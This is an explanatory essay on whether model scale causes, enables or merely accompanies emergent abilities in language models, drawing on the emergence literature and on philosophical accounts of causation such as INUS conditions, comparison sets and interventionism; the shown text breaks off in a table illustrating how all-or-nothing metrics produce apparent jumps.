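# Whether scale causes emergent abilities in language models or only enables them

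## Emergent abilities and the measures of scale

Emergent abilities of large language models are abilities that larger models have but smaller models lack, and that the smaller models' results do not predict. A large language model is a program that predicts text; ChatGPT and Claude run on such programs. Since about 2020, developers have made the models larger, trained them on more text and used more computing power, and performance on many tests has improved steadily. On other tests, including three-digit addition, unscrambling the letters of a word and exam questions in 57 subjects, scores stayed near the level of guessing over a wide range of model sizes and then rose well above it. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a survey of the literature, reports that the best-known catalogue lists 137 such abilities.

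Researchers disagree about how model size, data and computing power relate to emergent abilities. These factors may cause the abilities. They may be necessary for an ability that something else causes, such as the content of the training text. Or they may only grow alongside the actual cause. A developer who wants or fears a particular ability would act differently in each case. The question also matters to governments. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that if dangerous abilities arrive suddenly and without warning, there may be no time to put safeguards in place.

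### Training a language model

These models are transformers, a type of neural network. A neural network is a long calculation containing a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. The model takes in text as tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words or short groups of digits, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The parameters start out random, so the first predictions are worthless. The training program then works through hundreds of billions of tokens of text, compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. Nobody writes in any facts or skills. Programmers specify only the general procedure for learning from data, as CSET explains, and they find out what a model can do by testing it afterwards.

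The quantity that training pushes down is the loss. Take the probability p that the model gave to the correct token before seeing it. The loss on that token is −ln p, and the average over a text of T tokens is

L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token t, given all tokens before it), summed over t = 1 to T.

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69. At one quarter the loss is 1.39, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss L, or 2 and 4 in these examples. The average loss on general text is the pre-training loss. Pre-training is the first and longest stage of training. Developers usually follow it with shorter stages, called fine-tuning or post-training, in which they train the model further on selected examples or on ratings of its answers. Pre-training loss falls smoothly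 and predictably as models grow, which makes an abrupt change on a particular task surprising.

A transformer is a stack of layers, each of which revises the model's internal representation of every token. Each layer contains several attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. A head gives each earlier token a weight and draws on the tokens in proportion to their weights. In the text "412 plus 305 is", a head processing the last word might put nearly all its weight on one of the two numbers. Together, the weights form the head's attention pattern. Researchers can inspect these patterns, and they can switch off a single head to see which skills get worse.

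Training also involves chance. A number called the seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as the initial parameters and the order of the texts. Repeating a run with only the seed changed produces a different model, which may have different abilities. Developers also save copies of the model during a run, called checkpoints. A checkpoint from halfway through has as many parameters as the finished model but has trained on only half the text, so researchers can compare a series of checkpoints to see when a single model gains an ability.

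### Parameters, tokens and compute

"Scale" covers three quantities: the number of parameters (N), the number of training tokens (D) and the training compute (C), which is the total count of arithmetic operations that training takes. The usual abbreviation for such operations is FLOPs. A rule of thumb connects the three:

C ≈ 6 × N × D.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Processing the token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

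One of the GPT-3 models that OpenAI described in 2020 has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The rule gives 6 × (13 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) = 2.34 × 10²² operations. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which made the term common, lists 2.31 × 10²² for this model.

Changing one of the three quantities therefore changes at least one of the others. Doubling the parameters doubles the compute if the amount of text stays the same, and halves the amount of text if the compute stays the same. How the quantities change together depends on the model family, a set of models that a developer trained with the same recipe at several sizes. All eight GPT-3 models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, had 300 billion training tokens, so in this family compute rises in step with parameters while the amount of data stays constant.

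Parameter count, training data and compute can rank the same models differently. DeepMind's Gopher has four times as many parameters as its Chinchilla (280 billion against 70 billion), but Chinchilla was trained on about four times as much text (1.34 trillion tokens against 325 billion). Their training compute was almost equal, at 5.46 × 10²³ operations for Gopher and 5.63 × 10²³ for Chinchilla. Parameter count is also harder to interpret for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for any one token.

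Wei and colleagues used compute as the measure of scale in most of their graphs. They report that curves plotted against parameter count look much the same, because most model families increased compute and parameters roughly in proportion. They did not plot results against the amount of training data, because many families kept it fixed.

### The 2022 definition and the case of three-digit arithmetic

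Wei and colleagues define an emergent ability as one that is "not present in smaller models" but is present in larger ones. The idea goes back to the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different", by way of a blog post in which the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt described emergence as qualitative change that results from quantitative change. CSET observes that the definition omits suddenness and unpredictability, though Wei and colleagues plainly had both in mind. Both appear in their description of the typical scaling curve, which plots performance against scale, usually with a separate model at each point. Performance stays near random guessing up to some threshold and then rises substantially above that level. The scale at which this first happens in a given model family is the threshold scale.

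Applying the definition takes some judgement, because no fixed rule settles what counts as near-random. Two of the authors went through 210 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of tests contributed by many researchers. They reviewed the tasks by hand and labelled as emergent only those on which they confidently agreed.

One of these tests covers addition and subtraction of three-digit numbers and multiplication of two-digit numbers. It uses few-shot prompting, in which the prompt shows a few solved examples (two in this case) followed by a new problem, and the model must continue the text with the answer. The model's parameters do not change. Performing a new task from examples in the prompt alone is called in-context learning.

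Wei and colleagues compared GPT-3 with LaMDA, a family of models from Google. In both, scores lay close to zero while training compute grew by several orders of magnitude. GPT-3 then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations, with the 13-billion-parameter model, and LaMDA at about 10²³, with a model of 68 billion parameters (69 billion in the paper's list of models). The models on either side of the two thresholds were these:

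| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (operations) | Arithmetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 300 billion | 1.20 × 10²² | near zero |
| GPT-3 | 13 billion | 300 billion | 2.31 × 10²² | clearly above zero |
| LaMDA | 29 billion | 132 billion | 2.30 × 10²² | near zero |
| LaMDA | 68–69 billion | 292 billion | 1.20 × 10²³ | clearly above zero |

The GPT-3 and LaMDA models in the two middle rows used almost the same compute, but only the GPT-3 model could do any appreciable part of the test, even though the LaMDA model has more than twice the parameters. The LaMDA model had less than half as much training text, but the two families also differ in the content of that text and in other details of how they were built, so it is unclear from this comparison which difference mattered. The spacing of the models also limits how precisely the thresholds can be located.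 LaMDA's could lie anywhere between 2.3 × 10²² and 1.2 × 10²³ operations, since Google trained no model of the family in between.

A model can cross the threshold for an ability while it still gets most of the problems wrong. For three-digit addition on its own, Berti and colleagues cite figures from Ganguli and colleagues in which a model of 6 billion parameters is correct 1 per cent of the time, one of 13 billion 8 per cent, and one of 175 billion 80 per cent. The threshold also depends on the test. Wei and colleagues place it at 175 billion parameters for addition and subtraction of four- and five-digit numbers. Another BIG-Bench arithmetic task emerged at 1 billion, and several under the name "simple arithmetic" improved smoothly and so do not count as emergent.

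These results come from models that are now several generations old. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, gave GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and four other systems 100 random additions at each length from 1 to 100 digits, and told them to write just the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers grew longer. Most of the systems made a noticeable share of errors by 20 digits, with occasional failures even at two or three. The exception was a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code and mostly used a short program to do the sums.

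How much a model writes before it answers also matters. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that GPT-5 got 98.4 per cent of answers right in an addition test at the maximal reasoning setting and 76.6 per cent at the minimal one, counting an answer as right if its first 15 significant digits were correct. Researchers now also study addition in models smaller than the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model on sums of two, four and six digits, though its final version often failed to end its answer at six digits.

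In the 2022 paper, Wei and colleagues explicitly reject the idea that a given ability requires a given scale. They write that the scale at which an ability first appears is "not an immutable property of the ability", since better training data might produce it with less compute or fewer parameters. They also thought it likely that the models of the time had not been trained in the best way.

They also warn against relying on any single measure, and recommend viewing emergence as "a function of many correlated variables". As an example, they plotted the scores of Gopher and Chinchilla on MMLU, the 57-subject exam mentioned above, against compute, parameters and perplexity on a fixed body of Wikipedia text. The curves for compute and perplexity looked alike because the two happened to be closely correlated in these models. They thought the correlation might not last once developers moved to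 other designs.

### Three answers

One answer is that scale causes the ability. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) leaned towards this answer in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, when they credited "scaling up" with greatly improving few-shot performance. Wei and colleagues also lean towards it when they discuss Word in Context, a test of word meaning on which even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance. The GPT-3 team suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause, but Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the major redesign the team had proposed.

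On another view, scale only enables the ability, meaning that something else causes it but could not do so without scale. Wei and colleagues also support this view, calling scale "not the singular factor" and listing 14 tasks on which a 62-billion-parameter PaLM model beat chance while larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not. In later work that Berti and colleagues survey, Gu and colleagues point to the mixture of training data, Zhao and colleagues to chance variation between random seeds once a model has enough capacity, and Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell to a reorganisation inside the network.

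Scale may also merely accompany the ability. Berti and colleagues report that Du and colleagues trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and found that performance on certain tasks rose sharply once pre-training loss fell below a particular value, often regardless of the model's size. Size would then be a proxy for loss, unless size acts by lowering loss. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that performance rises smoothly with scale and that the apparent jump comes from metrics that give no credit for nearly correct answers.

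## Cause, necessary condition and enabling condition

Whether scale causes an ability or only enables it depends on how a cause differs from an enabling condition. When someone strikes a match and it lights, most people would call the strike the cause. The oxygen in the air is an enabling condition, because the match would not have lit without it but few people would call it the cause. The difference is easy to recognise in examples but hard to define, because the match needed both the strike and the oxygen.

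### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A condition is necessary for a result if the result never occurs without it, and sufficient if the result always occurs with it. If only those language models in a group with at least 10 billion parameters can add, then having at least 10 billion parameters is necessary for addition within that group. It is also sufficient if every model in the group of at least that size can add.

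Many of the things people call causes are not both necessary and sufficient for their effects. *Causes and Conditions* (Mackie, 1965) gives the example of a house fire that experts say was caused by a short circuit. The experts do not mean that the short circuit was necessary, because an overturned oil stove could also have set the house alight. They also do not mean that it was sufficient, because there would have been no fire without flammable material nearby, or with a sprinkler in the right place.

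Together with the flammable material and the lack of a sprinkler, however, the short circuit was sufficient, and those other conditions would not have started a fire on their own. Mackie described the short circuit as "an insufficient but necessary part of a condition which is itself unnecessary but sufficient", and took the name INUS condition from the initials. By a "necessary part" he meant a non-redundant one. The rest of the set would not have been enough by itself, although some other factor might have filled the gap. In symbols, the result P has a necessary and sufficient condition of this form:

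P occurs if and only if (A and X) or Y.

Here A is the short circuit, X is everything else it needed to start the fire, and Y covers all the other ways the fire could have started. A is an INUS condition if neither A nor X is sufficient alone.

An INUS condition is also necessary if it belongs to every sufficient set. Mackie's example is the yellow fever virus. It is not sufficient for the disease, since some people are immune, but nobody gets the disease without it, and people call it *the* cause. A factor can therefore be both a necessary condition and a cause.

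On this analysis, someone who says that the short circuit caused the fire usually claims that it belongs to a set of conditions sufficient for the fire, that it occurred along with the rest of the set, and that no sufficient set without it was complete at the time. The last claim is false when lightning strikes a barn full of straw just as a tramp drops a burning cigarette in the same place, because either would have been enough to start the fire. Mackie thought that the ordinary concept of a cause gives no clear answer in such cases.

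An experimenter can establish that A belongs in the formula without knowing the rest of it. A controlled experiment compares two cases that differ only in A. If the result occurs with A and not without it, A belongs to at least one sufficient set. This inference requires that the result has some necessary and sufficient condition, and that the experimenter has overlooked no other relevant difference. If the two cases differ in several ways, the experiment shows only that at least one of them matters. Mackie called the process of narrowing these down "progressive localization". For example, people first learn that drinking wine causes intoxication, and later experiments identify alcohol as the ingredient responsible.

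Scale is a cluster of this kind. When a developer increases parameters and compute together and a new ability appears, the comparison shows at most that something in the cluster belongs to a set of conditions sufficient for the ability. Researchers have to vary the parameters and the length of the calculation separately to find out which it is.

The INUS analysis does not separate causes from enabling conditions. The flammable material is also an insufficient but non-redundant part of the same sufficient set, so it is as much an INUS condition as the short circuit. Mackie accepted this and thought it "quite arbitrary" to call one such part the main cause and another a secondary one.

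### Comparison sets

The psychologists Cheng and Novick (1991), in *Causes versus enabling conditions*, started from the observation that a cause and an enabling condition can have the same logical relation to an effect. Suppose a plane crashes because a component fails. The crash would not have happened if the component had worked, or if there had been no gravity. Together with other factors, such as the failure of a backup system, these two were sufficient for the crash. Yet investigators name the component failure as the cause and take gravity for granted. An account that uses only necessity and sufficiency, applied to everything a person knows about crashes, cannot explain this difference.

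Cheng and Novick's explanation is that a causal question concerns a limited group of cases, which they call the focal set (here, the comparison set). Within this group, people estimate how much difference a factor makes:

ΔP = P(effect, given the factor) − P(effect, given its absence).

A factor is a cause if it noticeably raises the probability of the effect within the comparison set. If the factor is present in every case, ΔP cannot be calculated because there are no cases without it. The factor is then an enabling condition if it makes a difference in another comparison set, and irrelevant if it makes no difference in any.

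When people ask what caused a forest fire, they compare the day of the fire with other days in the same forest. Lightning struck that day but not on most others, so it is the cause. Oxygen was present every day, but it makes a difference when the comparison includes places without air, so it is an enabling condition. Stones on the forest floor make no difference in either comparison.

This solution allows that lightning and oxygen have the same logical relation to fire across all cases. They differ only within the cases that the question covers. Mackie called a similar notion the causal field. For example, the influenza virus can answer the question of what causes influenza in human beings, but it cannot explain why only some of the people exposed to it fall ill, because it is present in all of them.

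Cheng and Novick tested their explanation on 78 students. In one story, a farmer's corn matured in fields with rich soil and failed in exhausted soil, while sunlight and water were the same everywhere. In the other, dandelions grew in the sunny parts of a yard but not in the shade, while soil and water were the same. All the students knew that plants need nutrients, sunlight and water. Ninety per cent called nutrients a cause in the corn story, against 7 per cent in the dandelion story. Only 12 per cent called sunlight a cause in the corn story, against 93 per cent in the dandelion story. Most students called water, which never varied, only a condition in both stories.

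The experiment also tested a rival explanation, that people call a factor a cause when it is abnormal. The researchers made the rich soil common in one version of the corn story and rare in another, and did the same with sunlight in the yard. These changes hardly affected the answers. The reported percentages exclude the 11 to 17 per cent of students, depending on the story, who took the question to be about a different comparison.

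Another possibility is that a cause is whichever factor the person asking does not yet know about. In an experiment with 76 students, a gardener explained why her plants were healthy, either to her mother or to an alien who knew nothing about plants. Students playing the gardener mentioned sunlight more often to the alien (26 per cent against 5 per cent). But the listener's knowledge did not affect what students regarded as a cause. When the researchers asked whether sunlight was a cause or a condition, about a fifth called it a cause in both versions.

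Both experiments test how people use the word "cause" in short stories that state which factor varied. They cannot show that one thing causes another whenever the two vary together, and Cheng and Novick do not claim this. Two effects of a common cause also vary together, even when neither causes the other. Cheng and Novick suggest that calculating ΔP separately for cases with and without a suspected third factor could rule this out, but they leave the problem open.

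### An invented group of models

The same calculation applies to language models. The eight models below are invented, and each factor has only two values. A large model has 10 billion parameters and a small one has 1 billion. The training text either includes sums with their answers or does not, and the network is either a transformer or some simpler kind.

| Model | Size | Sums in the training text | Architecture | Can it add? |
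|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | large | yes | transformer | yes |
| 2 | small | yes | transformer | no |
| 3 | large | no | transformer | no |
| 4 | small | no | transformer | no |
| 5 | large | yes | simpler network | no |
| 6 | small | yes | simpler network | no |
| 7 | large | no | simpler network | no |
| 8 | small | no | simpler network | no |

A researcher who compares models 1 and 2 varies only size. ΔP for size is 1 − 0 = 1, so size is the cause. Both models are transformers trained on text that contains sums, so architecture and data are enabling conditions.

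Another researcher compares models 1 and 3. Both are large, but only one had sums in its training text. In this comparison, data is the cause and size is an enabling condition. When models 1 and 5 are compared, architecture is the cause, even though the facts about model 1 are the same in every comparison.

When all eight models are compared, one of the four large models can add and none of the four small ones can, so ΔP for size is 1/4 − 0/4 = 0.25. ΔP is the same for sums in the training data and for architecture, so the full table gives no reason to call size more or less of a cause than data.

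The tie does not show that the factors work together. Cheng and Novick measure this with a second quantity, the effect of one factor when another is present minus its effect when the other is absent. Among the four transformers, making the model large raises the probability of addition from 0 to 1 if the text contains sums, and leaves it at 0 if the text does not. The difference is 1, whereas size alone and sums alone each have a ΔP of 0.5. The cause in this group is therefore best described as the combination of a large model and a text with sums.

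In these eight models, large size is also necessary for addition. It would no longer be necessary if someone trained a ninth model, a small transformer, on text that shows the working of every sum as well as the answer, and found that it could add. There would then be two sufficient sets of conditions: a large transformer with ordinary sums, and a transformer of either size with worked sums. Large size would be an INUS condition but not a necessary one. Size would still be the only difference between models 1 and 2, and the reason that one can add and the other cannot. Finding an ability in a small model therefore does not rule out size as a cause of that ability in larger models.

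### Interventions on scale

Cheng and Novick describe which factors people pick out as causes, while the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist theory explains what makes a factor a cause at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023), the theory holds that C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E, or at least its probability. An intervention is a manipulation of C that can affect E only through C. A randomised experiment is the standard example.

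The criterion excludes factors that merely accompany an effect. A man who takes birth control pills does not become pregnant, but stopping the pills would not change that, so they are not the cause. The criterion also covers relationships that hold only within a range. A spring's force rises in proportion to how far it is stretched, until the spring breaks, but stretching still causes the force within that range.

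In the invented table, enlarging model 2 would give it the ability to add, so size is a cause of that ability. Including sums in model 3's training text or rebuilding model 5 as a transformer would do the same for those models. All three factors are causes by this criterion, and so is the oxygen around the match. An interventionist can still speak of enabling conditions, but only as a kind of cause.

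Model training suits such tests because developers choose a model's size and its training text. But parameters, tokens and compute are not independent, so a developer who doubles the parameters must either double the compute or halve the text. Both are interventions on size and they test different things, so "the effect of size" could mean the result of either.

When compute is fixed, a larger model might gain from its extra parameters and lose as much from its shorter training, so finding no change in performance would not show that the number of parameters has no influence. Birth control pills are a well-known example of the same structure. They can cause thrombosis, but they also prevent pregnancy, which is itself a cause of thrombosis. If the two influences cancel out, the pills make no overall difference to the risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation*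 (2022) reports the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock's distinction between the net effect, which is zero here, and the nonzero component effect along each path.

Causal relationships also differ in how far they hold when background conditions change, which Woodward (2009) calls stability in *Causation in Biology*. The relationship between smoking and lung cancer is fairly stable because it holds for people with many different diets and surroundings. The relationship between a particular model size and the ability to add is much less stable. Wei and colleagues found that a GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters could do some of the arithmetic test, while a LaMDA model with 29 billion could do almost none of it. This counts against treating any parameter count as the general requirement for arithmetic, but it does not show that size had no effect within either family.

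### Whether the choice of "the" cause is objective

Many philosophers have thought that no objective fact singles out one of an event's causes as the cause. John Stuart Mill called the way people choose "capricious", and David Lewis called it "invidious discrimination". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this view with imaginary scientists from Venus, where the air contains no oxygen. They might name oxygen as the cause of a fire on Earth, while people here name the match. Neither group would be wrong, because their different expectations lead them to notice different parts of the same set of causes.

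The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré thought that people treat normal conditions as background and departures from them as causes. Oxygen is normal in a house, but in a laboratory that excludes it, an oxygen leak could be the cause of a fire. Cheng and Novick object that people also recognise causes of normal events, as when gravity makes things fall. Normality also doesn't distinguish conditions from irrelevant facts. If a man was wearing his wedding ring as usual when his flat exploded, the ring was as normal as the oxygen, but only the oxygen contributed to the explosion.

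Even so, normality may do more than guide what people choose to mention. The philosopher Ned Hall compared two kinds of case. In one, Billy has a grievance against a neighbour and tells Suzy that he will break the neighbour's window, so she stays at home, and he breaks it. Billy's grievance is a cause of the breakage even though Suzy would otherwise have broken the window herself. In the other, a falling boulder threatens a hiker, who sees it, jumps aside and survives. Few people would say that the boulder caused the hiker to survive. Yet equations of the same form describe what depends on what in both cases, so something outside the equations must account for the different judgements. Hall and several others look for it in the distinction between normal and abnormal states, but other philosophers reject this approach.

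Normality is an awkward test for telling causes from background conditions in language models, because what is normal changes quickly. A size that was exceptional in 2020 may be ordinary a few years later. If causes had to be abnormal, a model's size would at first have been a cause of its ability to add and would later have become a background condition, even though the model and its scores had not changed.

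Another defence of an objective choice comes from biology, where researchers dispute whether genes have a special role among the many things an organism needs to develop. *Causal Selection vs Causal Parity in Biology* (Weber, 2017) discusses a proposal by the philosopher Ken Waters. A factor is an actual difference maker in a population if it is a cause in Woodward's sense and its variation accounts for at least some of the variation in the effect. It is *the* actual difference maker if it accounts for all of that variation and no other factor does. A cause that could make a difference but does not vary in the population is only a potential difference maker. In a bacterium, variation in DNA sequence accounts for the variety of proteins. The machinery that assembles the proteins is just as necessary, but it is the same for all of them.

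Weber agrees with much of this but finds cases it does not fit. The cells that develop into red blood cells make only one protein, haemoglobin. Without variation there can be no actual difference maker, yet biologists describe the role of genes in these cells just as they do elsewhere. Weber proposes that the relevant variation is whatever biologically normal interventions could produce, even if it does not occur in the population.

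On both proposals, a researcher's interests determine which group of cases to study, but which factors vary within that group, and whether changing them would change the outcome, are matters of fact. All eight GPT-3 models were trained on the same number of tokens, so the amount of training text cannot explain why one of them can add and a smaller one cannot. Gopher and Chinchilla differ in both parameters and training tokens, so we cannot assume that either factor alone explains a difference in their abilities.

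Some philosophers hold that a causal claim compares the cause with a specific alternative. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul's smoking a pack a day rather than not at all seems to be a cause of his lung cancer, but his smoking one pack a day rather than two does not. The claim that size caused GPT-3's arithmetic ability is likewise incomplete without another size for comparison. Having 13 billion parameters rather than 6.7 billion might be why a model can do some three-digit addition, but having 175 billion rather than 13 billion cannot be why it can do any, since the 13-billion-parameter model already could.

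Two researchers who give different causes may therefore both be right. One may be asking why a large model can add when a small one cannot, and the other why only one of two large models can add. They disagree only if they are making the same comparison.

### Whether an ability appears, and which one

Causes also differ in how much control they give over the effect. Lewis used "influence" for a relationship in which many different changes to the cause would produce correspondingly different changes in the effect. Woodward develops this into causal specificity, which also depends on how close a relationship comes to having one cause for each effect and one effect for each cause. DNA is highly specific in this sense because it has a great many possible sequences, and changing the sequence can change which protein the cell makes.

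Other causes work more like a switch. Calcott (2017), in *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction*, considers cases where the presence of one protein triggers the formation of an entire body part. Biologists say such a protein "permits" the development, whereas an instructive cause helps determine what develops. Calcott explores Woodward's suggestion that specificity can make this distinction precise.

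The distinction resembles what many people seem to mean when they say that scale only enables an ability. Consider two more hypothetical large transformers, one trained on text rich in sums and the other on text rich in French. The first learns to add and the second learns to translate from French, while small models trained on the same texts learn neither. In this example, the text determines which ability a model can learn, and size determines only whether the model learns it.

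Real models do not fit this picture neatly. In the figures from Ganguli and colleagues, accuracy at three-digit addition keeps rising well beyond the size at which the ability first appears. If size is responsible, it affects how accurately a model adds as well as whether it can add at all. Size may also affect which abilities a model has, since the threshold in GPT-3 is higher for four- and five-digit sums than for three-digit ones. A developer who kept the training text and method fixed could choose a size that gives a model three-digit addition but not the longer sums.

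Specificity is a matter of degree and depends on how one describes the effect. A model's size may be a fairly specific cause of its accuracy on a given task, but hardly a specific cause of whether it learns arithmetic or French. Weber thinks Woodward's condition is too permissive to pick out by itself the causes biologists emphasise. The same caution applies to language models. A specific relationship between training text and abilities would show that the text has a distinctive role, but the other factors would still be causes.

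### Four claims that experiments can test

Under Woodward's criterion, a factor is a cause if manipulating it changes the outcome. The statement that scale is "a necessary condition rather than a cause" is incomplete, and by this criterion it comes close to contradicting itself. If no training could teach addition to a model below a certain size, then replacing a model that can add with one below that size would always remove the ability, so scale would be a cause.

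In Cheng and Novick's sense of "enable", the statement that scale only enables emergent abilities can be true only for a comparison set in which every model is large enough, and it would be false for a set in which only size varies. Testing the statement requires separating its possible meanings.

| Claim | How to test it | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity: no model below a certain size can acquire the ability | Train small models with many different texts, methods and architectures | A small model acquires the ability |
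| Insufficiency: a large size does not guarantee the ability | Hold size fixed and vary text, training and architecture | Every model of that size acquires the ability |
| Mediation: size affects the ability only through some other factor | Compare models that differ in size but have the same value of that factor | Large and small models still differ in the ability |
| Lack of specificity: size affects whether abilities appear, not which ones | Vary size with the text fixed, then text with size fixed | A change in size alone replaces one ability with another |

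A given scale is necessary for an ability if no smaller model can acquire it under any training considered. The scale at which the ability appears in one model family does not establish this, because another training recipe might produce it with fewer parameters. A single smaller model with the ability refutes the claim of necessity, whereas failure to find one is only as convincing as the search was thorough. Whether or not that scale is necessary, size could still be a cause, just as a short circuit can cause a fire that could have started another way.

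The claim that scale is insufficient for emergent abilities is the easiest of these claims to accept. It also does the least to undermine the view that scale is a cause, because almost everything people call a cause is insufficient by itself. If large models fail without suitable text, then text matters too, but text is also insufficient if small models fail with it.

Scale would still be a cause of abilities if it acted through a mediating variable. In an example from Cheng and Novick, a gardener is less conscientious about a drought than her neighbours, so she waters her plants more and they grow. Her lack of conscientiousness is a cause of the growth, although it acts only through the watering. If models with equal pre-training loss have equal abilities whatever their size, size may likewise act by lowering the loss. That conclusion also requires evidence that increasing size lowers the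 loss, because otherwise size would only be correlated with the factor that affects abilities.

Scale could be the cause of an ability's appearance even if it doesn't determine which ability appears. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a room with two lamps, in which Filipa sets a switch to send current to the right lamp rather than the left, and Phoebe turns on the power. Filipa determines which lamp lights the room, but the room would have been lit whichever way she set the switch. Phoebe's action doesn't affect which lamp lights, yet people naturally call it the cause of the light. If training text determines which abilities a model acquires, and size determines whether it acquires any of them, then size corresponds to Phoebe's turning on the power.

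## What the correlation between scale and ability shows

Language models with more parameters and more training compute usually score higher on tests. But when Wei and colleagues sorted the tasks in BIG-Bench, they found dozens on which no model beat chance, and five on which larger models did worse. Whether size explains why large models succeed at emergent tasks depends on what else differs between them and small models.

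### Comparisons within and between model families

A developer who trains a family of models chooses each model's size before training and keeps most other choices the same, so a model's abilities cannot have influenced its size. A scaling curve for a single family is therefore close to the result of an intervention on size. Comparisons between families are only observational, because other differences could explain the results. For example, OpenAI and Google chose different training texts, architectures, training settings and tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens), and any of these could explain why a model from one company can do something that a model from the other cannot.

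Even within a model family, developers seldom change one quantity at a time. In the GPT-3 and PaLM families, compute rose with parameters while the amount of training text stayed the same, at 780 billion tokens for each of the three PaLM models. LaMDA's parameters and training tokens both more than doubled at the step where it began to do three-digit arithmetic, so one cannot tell from the curve which of them mattered. Chinchilla's results on the MMLU exam have the same problem, because parameters grew tenfold and training text almost sevenfold between its two largest models.

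Sometimes a test favours one family of models. The questions in TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model answers truthfully, were chosen specifically to defeat GPT-3, and no GPT-3 model beat chance. DeepMind's Gopher scored more than 20 per cent above chance at 280 billion parameters. Gopher's advantage over GPT-3 is not evidence about size, because the questions targeted only GPT-3. The comparison between Gopher models of different sizes is better evidence. The version with 7 billion parameters was trained on nearly as much text as the largest one and did not beat chance.

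### Word in Context

The best evidence for scale as a cause comes from Word in Context, a test on which researchers had blamed models' failures on something other than scale. Each question gives two sentences containing the same word and asks whether the word means the same thing in both, so guessing gets half of them right. With one solved example in its prompt, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing. With several examples it reached about 55 per cent on one set of questions, but Wei and colleagues note that this small gain did not seem to come from scale and did not hold up on the official test set. Chinchilla also failed, despite using more compute.

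Brown and colleagues suspected two causes. GPT-3 reads only from left to right, so its representation of a word in the first sentence cannot contain information from the second sentence. It was also trained to predict the next token, whereas some other models are trained to repair damaged text. The researchers suggested training a model of about the same size that reads in both directions.

PaLM kept the left-to-right design. Its 62-billion-parameter version used 2.9 × 10²³ operations in training, slightly fewer than the largest GPT-3 model. The 540-billion-parameter version used almost nine times as many, and its score rose above chance. Both versions were trained on the same number of tokens, so moving from the smaller to the larger is an intervention on the number of parameters, with compute rising in proportion. By Woodward's criterion, scale is a cause of this ability in the PaLM family.

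The result also shows that a left-to-right model can do the test. Architecture may still matter, because a model that reads in both directions might pass at a much smaller size. In that case, architecture and size would both be causes, and one could partly make up for the other. The result does not show that GPT-3 would have passed with 540 billion parameters, because PaLM also differs from GPT-3 in its training text.

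### Fourteen tasks on which a smaller model did better

On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a smaller model outperformed a larger one. The tasks include guessing a film from emoji, solving logic grid puzzles, understanding metaphors and answering questions in Persian.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (operations) | Score on the 14 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 62 billion | 780 billion | 2.90 × 10²³ | above chance |
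| LaMDA | 137 billion | 674 billion | 5.54 × 10²³ | near chance |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.14 × 10²³ | near chance |

PaLM had the fewest parameters and the least compute of the three, so neither quantity can explain its success. But it was trained on the most text, 2.6 times as much as GPT-3, which makes it the largest model in that respect if scale includes the number of training tokens. It had only 16 per cent more training text than LaMDA, which seems too little to explain its success on 14 tasks, though the table does not rule that out.

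Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM had better training data than LaMDA, with more computer code and more languages. They also mention architectural differences, such as splitting numbers into separate digits. Nobody had trained versions of PaLM with each of these differences removed, and Wei and colleagues thought doing so would be too expensive. The effects of data, architecture and amount of text have therefore not been separated. Splitting numbers into digits is unlikely to help a model with metaphors, but the 14 tasks may not share a single explanation.

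Wei and colleagues conclude that a model needs both PaLM's training data and 62 billion parameters to answer the Persian questions. PaLM's 8-billion-parameter version was trained on the same number of tokens and failed, which is good evidence that size matters in this family. The claim about data depends on comparing PaLM with other families, so PaLM's architecture could explain its success instead. Google trained no PaLM model between 8 and 62 billion parameters, so the size PaLM needs could be well below 62 billion.

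### Whether there is a jump to explain

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue that the jump in a typical scaling curve can come from the metric, the rule that turns a model's outputs into a score. They start by assuming that the loss on each token falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows:

loss(N) = (N/c)^α, where c is positive and α is negative.

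The probability of getting one token right is then p = exp(−loss), which also rises smoothly. Suppose the answer to a sum has five tokens and the examiner gives credit only if all five are correct. If mistakes on different tokens are independent, the probability of credit is p⁵. If the examiner instead counts wrong tokens, the average count is 5 × (1 − p).

| Accuracy per token (p) | All five correct (p⁵) | Average number of wrong tokens |
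|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.002 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.5 |

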